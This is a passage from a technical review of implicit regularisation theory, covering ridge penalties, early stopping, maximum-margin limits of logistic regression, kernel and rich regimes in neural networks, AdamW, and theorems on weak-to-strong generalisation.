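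Weak directions already act as a penalty λ̃, so adding an explicit penalty λ gives a total penalty of about λ + λ̃. If λ̃ is larger than the best total penalty, the best explicit penalty is negative.

Hastie and colleagues give a simple model in which the best ridge penalty can be negative. The labels depend on d hidden variables through a linear rule whose coefficient vector has length 1. Each of the p observed features is a combination of those variables plus independent noise, with the two parts equally strong. When p is much larger than both d and the number of training examples n, the feature noise acts as a penalty, so ridgeless regression on the features behaves like ridge regression on the hidden variables with a penalty of d/n. The best penalty for that regression is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. If σ² is below 1, the built-in penalty is therefore too large.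 The best explicit penalty on the features is then about −(1 − σ²)p/n, and zero is the best non-negative penalty.

In simulations by Hastie and colleagues with 20 hidden variables and up to 400 examples, the ridgeless risk keeps falling as features are added beyond the interpolation point, as the theory predicts. Hastie and colleagues credit Kobak and colleagues (2020) with observing that the best penalty can vanish when the true parameters align with the strongest directions of the inputs. But they prove that the best penalty is positive in the limit when the true parameters have no special relation to those directions.

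So even if a ridge penalty does not help, strong regularisation may still be necessary, and the inputs may already be providing all of it.

### Gradient descent, ridge and one-pass SGD

The built-in penalty from the weak directions also limits how far gradient descent can reduce bias. Wu and colleagues prove that when gradient descent starts from zero and takes small steps, its bias is not much below that of the ridgeless solution at any stopping time. Stopping early can add to this regularisation but cannot reduce it.

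Their main result is that for every ridge penalty λ, some stopping time keeps the excess risk of gradient descent within a constant factor of ridge's. They prove that gradient descent with t = 1/λ satisfies the same upper bound as ridge, and for ridge that bound is known to be tight. The exception is when ridge's variance is so large that it does not generalise at all, in which case gradient descent can stop at time zero. The theorem assumes that the true rule is linear, that the signal is at most a constant multiple of the noise, and that the inputs are rotated and rescaled versions of independent, light-tailed variables. The constant factor in the result depends on how light the tails are and on the signal-to-noise ratio.

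Nothing similar holds in the other direction, and power-law problems show why. Let μᵢ fall like i^(−a) with a above 1, and let a number r ≥ 0 describe how far the signal concentrates in strong directions, with larger r meaning more concentration. The formal condition is that the sum of μᵢ^(1 − 2r)·wᵢ² stays bounded, where wᵢ is the true parameter along direction i. No method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than

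n^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar))

for all problems in this class. Gradient descent with the right stopping time achieves this rate for every a and r. The table gives the results for all three methods. One-pass SGD uses each example once, with step sizes that shrink during the run.

| Concentration of the signal | Gradient descent | Ridge | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below (a − 1)/(2a) | best rate | best rate | slower, n^(−2r) |
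| r from (a − 1)/(2a) to 1 | best rate | best rate | best rate up to logarithms |
| r above 1 | best rate | slower, n^(−2a/(1 + 2a)) | best rate up to logarithms |

Ridge does worse than gradient descent when the signal is concentrated because it cannot learn the strong directions fully without also fitting noise in the weak ones. Beyond r = 1, its rate stops improving as the problem gets easier, an effect called saturation. With a = 2 and r = 2, ridge has a rate of n^(−0.80) and gradient descent n^(−0.89). At a million examples, these rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, ignoring constants, so "polynomially worse" need not mean a large difference in practice.

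One-pass SGD underperforms when the signal is spread out because it runs out of data before reaching the best training time, which is of order n^(a/(1 + 2ar)). For r below (a − 1)/(2a), this order is larger than n, but a single pass with stable step sizes provides a training time of order n at most.

Wu and colleagues use benign overfitting to construct an example in which gradient descent does worse than one-pass SGD. All the signal lies in one direction of variance n^(−0.9), and at least n² further directions share a total variance of about 1. The built-in penalty is about 1/n, so gradient descent leaves a share of about n^(−0.1) of the signal unlearned. Its excess risk is therefore at least of order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, even without label noise, while that of one-pass SGD is of order (log n)/n.

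The difference arises because gradient descent reuses the same examples, so the weak directions gradually fit their labels. This removes the error that would otherwise keep updating the strong direction. One-pass SGD uses a new example at each step, and the weak directions contribute almost nothing to fitting it, so the full error continues to update the strong direction.

The example is only a proof of principle. With a million noiseless examples, one pass of SGD with the theorem's step sizes still has an excess risk of about 0.75, compared with about 0.04 for the minimum-norm solution. SGD does better than the minimum-norm solution only at sample sizes far larger than any real data set. Wu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent is at least as good as one-pass SGD, up to a constant, whenever the spectrum decays fast and without large gaps, as power laws and exponentials do. Benign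 overfitting cannot occur with such spectra.

In practice, most SGD training on small data sets makes several passes. Wu and colleagues point out that SGD with repeated full passes is the same as one-pass SGD if it stops after the first pass, and approaches gradient flow as its steps shrink. When well tuned, it should therefore be at least as good as both. Whether it can be better than both on a given problem is an open question.

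These results are consistent with the earlier finding that no method beats tuned ridge under a spherical prior, because the theorem on gradient descent ignores constant factors. Under that prior, gradient descent may be up to 21% worse than ridge without contradicting the theorem. The spherical prior also favours ridge. In a power-law problem, true parameters of equal size in every direction satisfy the boundedness condition only for r below (a − 1)/(2a), well below the value at which ridge saturates. Ridge falls behind by a growing factor only when the signal is much more concentrated than under the spherical prior.

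### Using a penalty and early stopping together

Practitioners often use weight decay and early stopping in the same run. Sonthalia and colleagues show that early stopping brings no benefit when the ridge penalty is large enough. The threshold is the best penalty, λ*, when training starts from zero and the prior is spherical.

With any smaller λ, gradient flow on the ridge objective passes the best share in each direction before it converges, at time

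log((s + λ*)/(λ* − λ)) / (s + λ)

Suppose that λ* = 0.1. Without a penalty, the best stopping times for eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are 2.4, 6.9 and 9.5, as in the previous section. With λ = 0.05, they are 2.9, 9.2 and 13.1. As λ approaches λ*, they all go to infinity and early stopping becomes useless, but a penalty well below λ* already makes it less urgent.

Sonthalia and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 40 examples and 100 parameters, where λ* was about 0.31. Stopping early helped at penalties of 0 and 0.06 but not at 0.31 or 0.49. They then used the pixels of 1,000 MNIST digits and, separately, 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as inputs, with artificial labels generated by a random linear rule plus noise. At one and a half times the best penalty, training to convergence was best under all six step-size schedules they tried. At half the best penalty, early stopping still helped,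 but less than with no penalty.

They also suggest that combining a smaller penalty with early stopping may outperform the best penalty alone. This cannot happen on average over their prior, because no choice of shares beats tuned ridge. It can happen for a particular true rule, such as one that lies mostly in the strong directions, where early stopping from zero has an advantage over ridge. In their simulation, the two approaches had similar risks.

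### Stopping times that depend on unknown quantities

Almost every guarantee in this section is for a well-chosen λ or t, and the right choice depends on quantities that a practitioner does not know. The best penalty, σ²γ, assumes a signal strength of 1 and requires the noise variance. In the power-law problems, the stopping time depends on both a and r. With a = 2 and a million examples, it is of order 250 if r = 1 and of order a million if r = 0.25. The theorem that matches gradient descent to a given ridge penalty mostly avoids this problem by setting t = 1/λ, but the practitioner still has to choose λ. Only the minimum-norm solution needs no tuning, and whether its test error is low depends on the spectrum and on where the signal lies.

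Sonthalia and colleagues also estimate the best stopping time using less information. They replace s in the formula with the average of the positive eigenvalues, which can be computed from the training inputs, but they still need the ratio of noise to signal to calculate λ*. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, where they had set that ratio themselves, the estimate was usually close to the best stopping time. When it was further off, stopping at the estimated time gave nearly the same risk as stopping at the best time.

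Held-out data can replace these unknowns because it directly measures the error they determine. Leave-one-out cross-validation omits each example in turn, fits the model to the rest and tests it on the omitted one. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large n and p, choosing the ridge penalty λ this way is as good as knowing the best λ. They expect the same for the stopping time of gradient descent but do not prove it. The search has to include the right candidates, since a grid of positive penalties cannot find a negative optimum. The held-out labels must also come from the same source as the labels used in the final evaluation.

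## Theorems for classifiers and neural networks

The theorems so far assume squared error and models that are linear in their parameters. Most classifiers, including language models, instead minimise the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. Neural networks are also nonlinear in their weights. Either difference can change the solution that gradient descent approaches, and therefore the effects of early stopping and weight decay.

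### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

A linear classifier for labels y = +1 and y = −1 computes a score w·x, called the logit, and predicts the sign of that score. The logistic loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x)))

This loss is positive for every finite w. Training data are linearly separable if some w gives every example the correct sign. An overparameterised linear model with linearly independent inputs can always separate them. Making such a w longer always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the parameters grow without limit.

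Only the direction of w matters for the predicted class. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after k steps the parameters are

ŵ·log k + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y·(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every training example. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded. The direction of w therefore approaches that of ŵ, which has the maximum margin: the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example is as large as possible. This is again a minimum-norm solution, with inequalities in place of the equations of least squares.

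The nearest examples determine the limit because the gradient from a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest scores, so each step adds a combination of those examples to w.

The theorem requires separable data, a small enough constant step size and a smooth loss with an exponential tail. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant steps. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum margin. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, momentum left the limit unchanged, but the adaptive optimiser Adam converged to a different direction.

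Unlike with squared error, the limiting direction does not depend on the starting point. Suppose the only training input is (1, 2), with label +1, and training starts from (2, −1). The component along (2, −1) still never changes, but the component along (1, 2) now grows without limit and eventually becomes much larger. This growth is very slow. At training time t = 1,000,000 the parameters still point 18 degrees away from (1, 2), and the angle does not fall to one degree until t exceeds 10^120. The starting point therefore matters in any run of realistic length.

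Slow growth of the parameters also makes the validation loss a misleading guide to when to stop. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows with the length of w, so the validation loss eventually rises. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs without regularisation, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, but its validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise monitoring the error rate. This is good advice if only the predicted class matters, but the rising loss is a problem if anyone uses the predicted probabilities.

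### Early stopping in logistic regression

Suppose the true probability of label +1 for some input is 0.8. The best logit is log 4, about 1.39, and its expected loss is about 0.50. A logit of 10 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.99995 and has an expected loss of about 2.0, because the loss is about 10 in the 20% of cases where the label is −1. A logit of 100 has an expected loss of about 20. All three logits give the same predicted class, which is wrong 20% of the time.

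Wu and colleagues prove that when an overparameterised logistic regression model trains to convergence on noisy labels, its expected logistic loss goes to infinity as its parameters grow. The mean squared error of its predicted probabilities also stays above a positive constant that depends on the strength of the signal. They assume normally distributed inputs with a finite total variance and labels drawn from a logistic model with true parameters w*.

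Early stopping avoids both problems. Let w*_k keep only the k components of w* that contribute most to the variance of the logit, and stop when the training loss falls to that of w*_k. Starting from zero with small steps, gradient descent then has an excess logistic loss of at most the order of

√(tr(Σ)·‖w*_k‖²/n) + (variance of the logit due to the omitted components)

up to logarithmic factors, where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the inputs. Both terms vanish if k grows slowly enough with n. The stopped model is therefore calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and its error rate approaches the lowest possible. This holds for every problem that meets the assumptions, unlike benign overfitting in linear regression, which depends on the spectrum. As noted earlier, the stopping rule depends on the unknown w*.

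If w* has finite length, a later stopping time gives a better bound. For example, if the input variances fall like i^(−2), the excess loss falls at least about as fast as n^(−2/3). Wu and colleagues do not think either bound describes the true trade-off between bias and variance, and they leave that question open. The exact formulas for least squares do not help here because the curvature of the logistic loss changes as w moves.

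One could object that the harm comes only from the length of w, and that rescaling the parameters after training would repair the probabilities. Wu and colleagues answer this with a theorem on the error rate, which does not depend on length. It covers problems in which only a few directions carry signal and the number of input dimensions is of order n log n. Every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error rate of at least a constant times

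1/√(log n)

Halving this bound requires quadrupling log n, for example by going from a thousand examples to a trillion. Every interpolating classifier therefore needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. Wu and colleagues conjecture that in some of these problems the maximum-margin classifier's excess error never falls to zero, even as n grows.

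Other theorems are more favourable to interpolation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that standard bounds guarantee good generalisation when the margin is large. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) bounds the error of the maximum-margin classifier when each class forms its own cluster of inputs and there are many more dimensions than examples. These results do not contradict the lower bound because they make different assumptions about the data. As in linear regression, whether an exact fit generalises well depends on the data, and early stopping is the safer choice when the labels are noisy.

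Early stopping also remains close to a ridge penalty. The general bounds given earlier for λ = 1/t apply here: an angle of at most 45 degrees and lengths within factors of 0.585 and 3.415. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, add a comparison of objective values for any starting point w0. At training time t, the quantity

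L(w_t) + (1/4t)‖w_t − w0‖²

lies between the lowest values of two penalised objectives, both anchored at w0, with penalties λ = 1/(2t) and λ = 2/t.

On separable data the two paths also approach the same direction. Wu and colleagues prove that if the examples that determine the margin span all the training inputs, the distance between the paths goes to zero for a suitable λ at each t. Without this condition the distance can grow without limit. In their counterexample with two examples and two parameters, it grows at least as fast as log log‖w‖, but is still tiny relative to ‖w‖.

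### Wide networks as linear models

Near its starting weights w0, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w0, x) + (w − w0)·∇f(w0, x)

The gradient ∇f(w0, x) is a fixed set of features, one per weight, and w − w0 is the parameter vector. Jacot and colleagues (2018) showed that these features barely change during training in very wide networks, and Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that such networks then follow the linear model's path. This is called the kernel regime or lazy regime.

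To see why width has this effect, take a network with m hidden units and the output

(1/√m)·(v1·φ(u1·x) + … + vm·φ(um·x))

where φ is a smooth function and all the weights start at a size of about 1. The output changes by about 1/√m per unit of movement in one of the weights u. Moving every one of them by 1/√m in the helpful direction therefore changes the output by about 1. With m = 10,000, each weight moves by about 0.01. The total distance is about 1, however wide the network is, while the starting vector has a length of about 100. The error of the linear approximation is of order 1/√m, here about 0.01, so the approximation holds throughout training.

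Large initial weights have the same effect at any width. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) study networks whose output is multiplied by c^D when all weights are multiplied by c. Making the initial weights α times as large multiplies the gradient features by α^(D − 1), so the weights need to move less to fit the same labels. Their movement relative to their initial size shrinks like α^(−D). Woodworth and colleagues credit Chizat and colleagues with the general result that, under some technical conditions, training enters the kernel regime as α goes to infinity.

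In this regime, the earlier results for linear regression with squared error apply to the displacement w − w0, with eigenvalues computed from the gradient features. For example, early stopping again resembles a penalty on w − w0. Ordinary weight decay is the exception because, in a run much longer than 1/λ_wd, it shrinks the large initial weights that the linear approximation depends on, which changes the features.

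Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) used this approach to prove that early stopping keeps a network from fitting wrong labels. Their network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and gradient descent on squared error trains only the hidden weights. The inputs form tight clusters, all inputs in a cluster have the same true class, and a limited fraction of the labels in each cluster is wrong. After a moderate number of steps, a wide enough network assigns the correct class to every training input, including those with wrong labels. Fitting the wrong labels requires the weights to move much farther from their initial values.

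A linear example shows the mechanism. The 100 inputs have the form c + 0.1·u_i, where c and the u_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Of the labels, 80 are +1 and the other 20, which are wrong, are −1. The eigenvalue along c is about 1, so gradient descent from zero learns the average label, 0.6, within a time of about 5. It then predicts about 0.6 for all 100 inputs, which is the correct sign even for the 20 with wrong labels.

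The model can tell the wrong labels apart from the others only by using the individual directions, whose eigenvalues are only 0.0001, so its predictions for the 20 mislabelled examples keep the correct sign until t is about 4,700. The distance from the start is about 0.6 after the model has learned the average and about 80 at the exact fit. Early stopping therefore works over a very wide range of stopping times. In this example, however, it helps only on the training inputs. The weak individual directions again absorb the noise, and a new member of the cluster has its own direction that was not in the training data, so its prediction is about 0.6 even at the exact fit.

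The theorem depends heavily on inputs being clustered by true class. If inputs from different classes were as close together as inputs from the same class, nothing would make gradient descent learn the correct labels sooner. The theorem also assumes that wrong labels are a minority in every cluster. If most of a cluster's labels gave the same wrong class, the network would learn that class first.

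### Small initial weights and sparse solutions

Woodworth and colleagues argue that the kernel regime misses much of what makes deep networks useful, because its features are fixed before training. They show what happens outside this regime using a diagonal linear network, which predicts β·x, as in linear regression, but represents each coefficient as a difference of squares, β_i = p_i² − q_i². Gradient descent acts on p and q, whose entries all start at the same value α, so every β_i starts at zero.

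Let s be the accumulated training error, meaning the integral over time of the label minus the prediction. With one training example and the loss used earlier, gradient flow multiplies p_i by exp(2x_i·s) and q_i by exp(−2x_i·s), which gives

β_i = 2α²·sinh(4x_i·s)

If α is large, a small s is enough to fit the label. Since sinh(z) is close to z for small z, the coefficients are nearly proportional to the inputs, as in the minimum-norm solution. If α is small, s must be large, where sinh grows exponentially. The coefficient on the largest input then fits the label before the others have grown much.

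The table applies this formula to the example from the start, with input (1, 2) and label 5.

| Initial weight α | Coefficients at the exact fit | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | −2.46 |

As α goes to zero, the coefficients approach (0, 2.5). This is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which is 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). It is also sparse, meaning some coefficients are zero. Every row has the same data, loss and set of possible predictors, so the difference comes only from how the model represents its coefficients and the scale at which training starts.

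Woodworth and colleagues prove, for any number of examples, that if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises a particular function of β. As α falls, this function changes gradually from the squared ℓ2 norm (the usual squared length) to the ℓ1 norm. A polynomially large α is enough to get close to the minimum-ℓ2 solution, but their guarantee for the minimum-ℓ1 solution needs an exponentially small α. If the training input in the example were (1, 1.1), reducing the unwanted coefficient tenfold would eventually require an α about 300,000 times smaller. Networks with small but realistic initial weights may therefore be between the two limits.

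The sparse solution predicts better when the true rule uses only a few of the inputs. If only r of d independent inputs matter, the minimum-ℓ1 solution generalises well from about r·log d examples, while the minimum-ℓ2 solution needs a number proportional to d. For d = 10,000 and r = 5, ignoring constants, that is about 46 examples compared with 10,000. If the true rule used all the inputs about equally, small initial weights would not give this advantage.

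The balance between layers matters as well as the scale. In a diagonal network with separate input and output weights, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) describes the balance by a number s between −1 and 1, which is zero when the two weights are equally large. The quantity that controls the regime is

α/(1 − s²)

With s = 0.99, a network behaves as if its initial scale were 50 times larger, so small initial weights do not guarantee a sparse solution. In that paper's experiments with a sparse true rule, balanced weights gave the lowest test error.

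These results complicate any attempt to predict test error from "the norm" of a trained model. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, ask how various norms of the same solution change as data are added. They consider the exact fit with the smallest ℓp norm, for p above 1 and up to 2, where the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |w_i|^p. Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs, label noise and a fixed ratio of parameters to examples. Once there are enough examples for the signal to dominate, the ℓr norm of the solution levels off if

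r > 2(p − 1)

and otherwise grows as n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))). For p = 1.9 the threshold is 1.8, so the ℓ1.9 norm eventually levels off, while the ℓ1 norm of the same solution grows roughly as n^0.44. A researcher who tracked only one of these norms could reach the opposite conclusion from one who tracked the other.

The number of examples at which this change occurs depends strongly on p. In simulations with 50,000 parameters and a single relevant input, it was about 1,400 for p = 1.5. For p = 1.9, it was beyond the range that Zhang and Louis tested. For p = 2, the ordinary minimum-norm solution, the change does not occur.

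They then trained diagonal linear networks, matching initial weights of 0.001, 0.066 and 0.229 to p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. The norms followed the same pattern, but this evidence is experimental, and they do not prove that the match is exact. The step size also mattered when the labels were noisy. With a small α, a step size of 0.1 made the ℓ1.1 norm keep growing with the amount of data, whereas with 0.001 it rose and then fell back towards a plateau. The initial scale alone therefore does not determine the solution when steps are finite. These results are not directly about test error, but they are a reason for caution about any measure of generalisation that depends on one norm.

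### Margins and weight decay in ReLU networks

Most practical networks use nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous: multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^D, where D is the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2020) extended the maximum-margin result to such networks. They assume that gradient flow minimises the logistic or a similar loss and at some point fits the training data well enough. From then on, a slightly smoothed version of the margin, divided by ‖w‖^D, never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

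minimise ‖w‖² subject to y·f(w, x) ≥ 1 for every training example

A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. For example, in the diagonal network, which is also homogeneous, with input (1, 2) and label +1, the shortest weights that satisfy the constraint give the coefficients (0, 0.5). The coefficients (1, 0) also correspond to a stationary point, but with twice the squared weight length. If the weights for the second input start at zero, they stay there, and training approaches the direction of this worse solution.

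The margin in this result is also relative to the length of the weights, which is not the same as the complexity of the function. In the diagonal network, the smallest squared length of weights that represent β is the ℓ1 norm of β. The theorem therefore suggests that training leads to a sparse classifier, even from large initial weights, although a network that starts in the kernel regime can take extremely long to reach it. For nonlinear networks, Soudry and colleagues expect many maximum-margin solutions with equally short weights, so something else must determine which one gradient descent reaches.

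Weight decay raises the same question of what short weights imply about the function. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, the answer is simple. Each hidden unit contributes

v·max(0, u·x + b)

Multiplying u and b by some c > 0 and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged. It does change the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²), which is smallest when u and v are equally large and then equals λ|u·v|. Now |u·v| is the change in the function's slope where the unit switches on. If the biases b carry no penalty, the total cost is therefore λ times the sum of these changes, or

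λ·∫|f″(x)|dx

Savarese and colleagues (2019) proved this for infinitely wide networks, with an extra term that can arise from the function's overall slope. A quadratic penalty on the weights is thus an ℓ1 penalty on the hidden units. It favours functions with few or gentle bends, which no kernel method does. By the same argument, the penalty on a unit with several inputs is |v| times the length of its input weight vector.

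Small weights still do not determine the function. Take the four training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Both of these functions fit them exactly:

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

2·max(0, x − 1.5)

Each function has a total change in slope of 2, and no exact fit has less, because the average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. At x = 1.5 the first function predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0. Weight decay penalises them equally, so which one training reaches depends on the initial weights and the path of training. The result also describes the best solution of the penalised problem, which gradient descent on a finite network may not find.

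### When no norm explains the solution

Matrix factorisation was an early test of whether implicit regularisation always amounts to minimising a norm. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. The model represents the matrix as a product of two or more matrices, which makes it a linear network, and gradient descent trains the factors. Soudry and colleagues describe a conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that training converges to the completion with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) when the initial weights and step sizes are very small.

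Razin and Cohen (2020) found a counterexample in a 2 × 2 matrix whose top-left entry is unknown. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. The nuclear norm is smallest when the unknown entry is 0. Yet for about half of random initial values, gradient flow makes this entry, and therefore every norm of the matrix, grow without limit as the training loss goes to zero.

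The argument uses the determinant, which for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. If the factors start out suitably balanced, gradient flow never changes the determinant's sign. If the determinant starts out positive, ad therefore stays larger than bc. Training moves b and c towards 1 and d towards 0, so a must be larger than roughly 1/d. When d reaches 0.1, for example, a is above about 10. The matrix also gets closer to having rank one, because an ever smaller change to d would make its determinant zero. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that rank describes what training minimises here better than any norm does.

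This is one deliberately simple problem, and it does not affect the theorems on linear regression or the kernel regime. But it rules out the general claim that gradient descent on factorised models is always biased towards small norms. Early stopping would keep the unknown entry finite here, but the entry's value would depend on the stopping time and would not converge as training continued.

The optimiser can also change which norm matters. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so that no weight moves by much more than the step size η in one step. Decay removes ηλ_wd·|w_i| from the same weight, and the two balance when |w_i| is 1/λ_wd. Xie and Li (2024) proved a theorem that fits this picture. If AdamW converges, using gradients from the full data set and step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum, it converges to a stationary point of the original loss under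 the constraint

|w_i| ≤ 1/λ_wd for every weight

So the limit depends on the largest weight, whereas for plain gradient descent with weight decay it depends on the length of the whole vector. With λ_wd = 0.1, the largest allowed weight is 10, so in the two-parameter example the constraint allows (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) and does not select among them. With λ_wd = 1, no exact fit is possible, and the constrained optimum is (1, 1), which predicts 3 for a label of 5. Plain gradient descent with the same decay would end at about (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17. The theorem assumes convergence and does not cover how long it takes, so it may not describe a training run of ordinary length.

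### Early stopping when the features change

The kernel results show that early stopping resembles a penalty on distance from the initial weights, but only when the features stay fixed. Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation*, try to extend this to networks that learn features. They study networks with one hidden layer as the number of units m goes to infinity, with the output scaled by 1/m rather than 1/√m. Each unit must then move substantially to change the output. The state of the network is a distribution of units, and gradient flow moves this distribution.

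Their assumptions include a bounded activation function with a bounded slope, which excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows close approximations to it. The loss must be convex in the network's output and grow at most quadratically. They prove that at training time t the stopped network nearly minimises

L(ν) + (1/2t)·W(μ, ν)²

over all distributions ν. Here μ is the initial distribution and W is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square movement of the units that turns one distribution into the other. This is the familiar penalty anchored at the start with λ = 1/t.

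For small t, the stopped network's objective exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times t, but the untrained network's objective satisfies the same bound. The untrained network's weights have not moved, so its objective is the initial loss, and the proof works by showing that this loss exceeds the minimum by only an amount of order t. The theorem therefore does not establish that the stopped network is closer to the penalised solution than the untrained network is.

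Acciaio and colleagues also prove that if gradient flow converges to a distribution with zero loss, no other zero-loss distribution is nearer to the start, in a distance that weights each movement by the slope of the loss at that point. Movement along a set of exact fits adds nothing to this distance, because the slope there is zero. In the analogous two-parameter case, all exact fits on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 would be equally far from any given starting point, so the distance would not explain why training ends at a particular one. The theorem can distinguish between exact fits only when no path of zero length connects them.

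In their simulations, they trained a finite network with a capped ReLU and compared it with an approximate minimiser of the penalised objective, using each unit's own movement in place of the Wasserstein distance. For short training times, the two had moved similar distances from the initial weights. This is consistent with a closer correspondence than the theorem guarantees, although similar distances do not imply similar predictions.

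## Theorems on strong students trained by weak teachers

In the theorems so far, the label errors were random. When the labels come from another model, the errors are a fixed function of the input, so collecting more labels does not average them out. A student flexible enough to represent its teacher will reproduce it exactly, including its mistakes, if it trains long enough on enough of these labels. Such a student can beat the teacher only if something stops it from fitting the labels exactly.

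### The setting

A teacher f_T learns from true labels. A student f_S then receives new inputs with the teacher's predictions as labels, and never sees a true label. The theorems in this section mostly judge both models against the true rule f* by their squared error on new inputs:

L_T = average of (f_T(x) − f*(x))²

L_S = average of (f_S(x) − f*(x))²

The scale is such that predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that L_S is smaller than L_T. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the term in experiments on language models, measure its size by the performance gap recovered:

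(L_T − L_S) / (L_T − L_ceiling)

Here L_ceiling is the error the same student would have after training on true labels. The teacher is weak in some theorems because it has too few features, and in others because it has fitted noise.

Suppose the teacher has few features but unlimited true labels, and uses them as well as least squares allows. Its remaining error is then uncorrelated with its predictions, which implies that

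f_T = (1 − L_T)·f* + r

where r is uncorrelated with f* and has an average square of L_T(1 − L_T). The teacher's error therefore has two parts. Underestimating the true rule by a fraction L_T costs L_T², and the spurious part r costs the rest. For a teacher with an error of 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.09. A student that removed r and kept everything else would have an error of 0.01.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

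*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that early stopping can come close to this in two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. Training changes only the output weights, so both models are linear in their features. The teacher is narrow and the student is extremely wide. The student starts from zero and has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, so by time t it has learned the usual share, 1 − exp(−st), of the teacher's component along each direction.

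The gain depends on where the teacher's errors lie. Each random feature of a narrow teacher mixes strong and weak input directions, so the teacher cannot use a strong direction without picking up parts of many weak ones. Suppose the true rule lies in one direction of variance 1, there are 10,000 other directions of variance 1/300, and the teacher has 300 random features. An approximate calculation gives the teacher an error of 0.1. It learns 90% of the strong direction, and almost all of r is in the weak ones. The table shows the effect on the student.

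| Training time t | Share learned, strong direction | Share learned, weak directions | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.017 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

At t = 10 the student has a tenth of the teacher's error, and by t = 3,000 it is a copy of the teacher. The student never does better than the teacher on the strong direction, so its whole gain comes from leaving the weak directions near zero.

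Medvedev and colleagues prove two results for linear networks of this kind, both bounding the student's error in terms of the teacher's error, L_T. In the first, the true rule lies in k strong directions, the N weak directions have variance N^(−2/3), and the teacher has N^(2/3) features. The student's error is then at most of order k·L_T², up to logarithmic factors. In the second, L_T stays fixed as the problem grows, and the student's error is at most 100·L_T². This bound guarantees that the student beats the teacher only when L_T is below 0.01.

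For ReLU networks, the strong directions are low-degree polynomials in the inputs. If the true rule is an even polynomial of degree at most k in d inputs, and the teacher has at least on the order of d^(2k) units, the ratio L_S/L_T goes to zero as the teacher grows. With k = 2 and 32 inputs, this requires on the order of a million units. Medvedev and colleagues also derive a rate, L_S of order L_T^1.49 up to logarithms, but to do so they assume that the features behave like Gaussian variables with the same covariance.

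In their simulations, the gains appeared in much smaller networks. ReLU teachers with 16 to 256 units labelled data for a student with 16,384 units, and the true rule was a linear function of 32 input variables. At the best stopping time for each teacher, the student's error followed 1.18·L_T^1.85, where L_T is the teacher's error. By this fit, a teacher error of 0.5 gives a student error of about 0.33. For linear networks the fit was 1.12·L_T^2.03. In both cases, training for longer reduced the gain, and at convergence the student's error matched the teacher's. The best stopping time was found by comparing the student with the true rule, which is impossible with only the teacher's labels.

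### The quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no student of this kind can have an error much below L_T². Their proof uses a property they call shrinkage optimality, which means that multiplying the model's predictions by a number between 0 and 1 cannot bring them closer to its training labels. Least squares on any set of features has this property, as do gradient flow from zero at every stopping time and training with a convex penalty that is smallest at zero.

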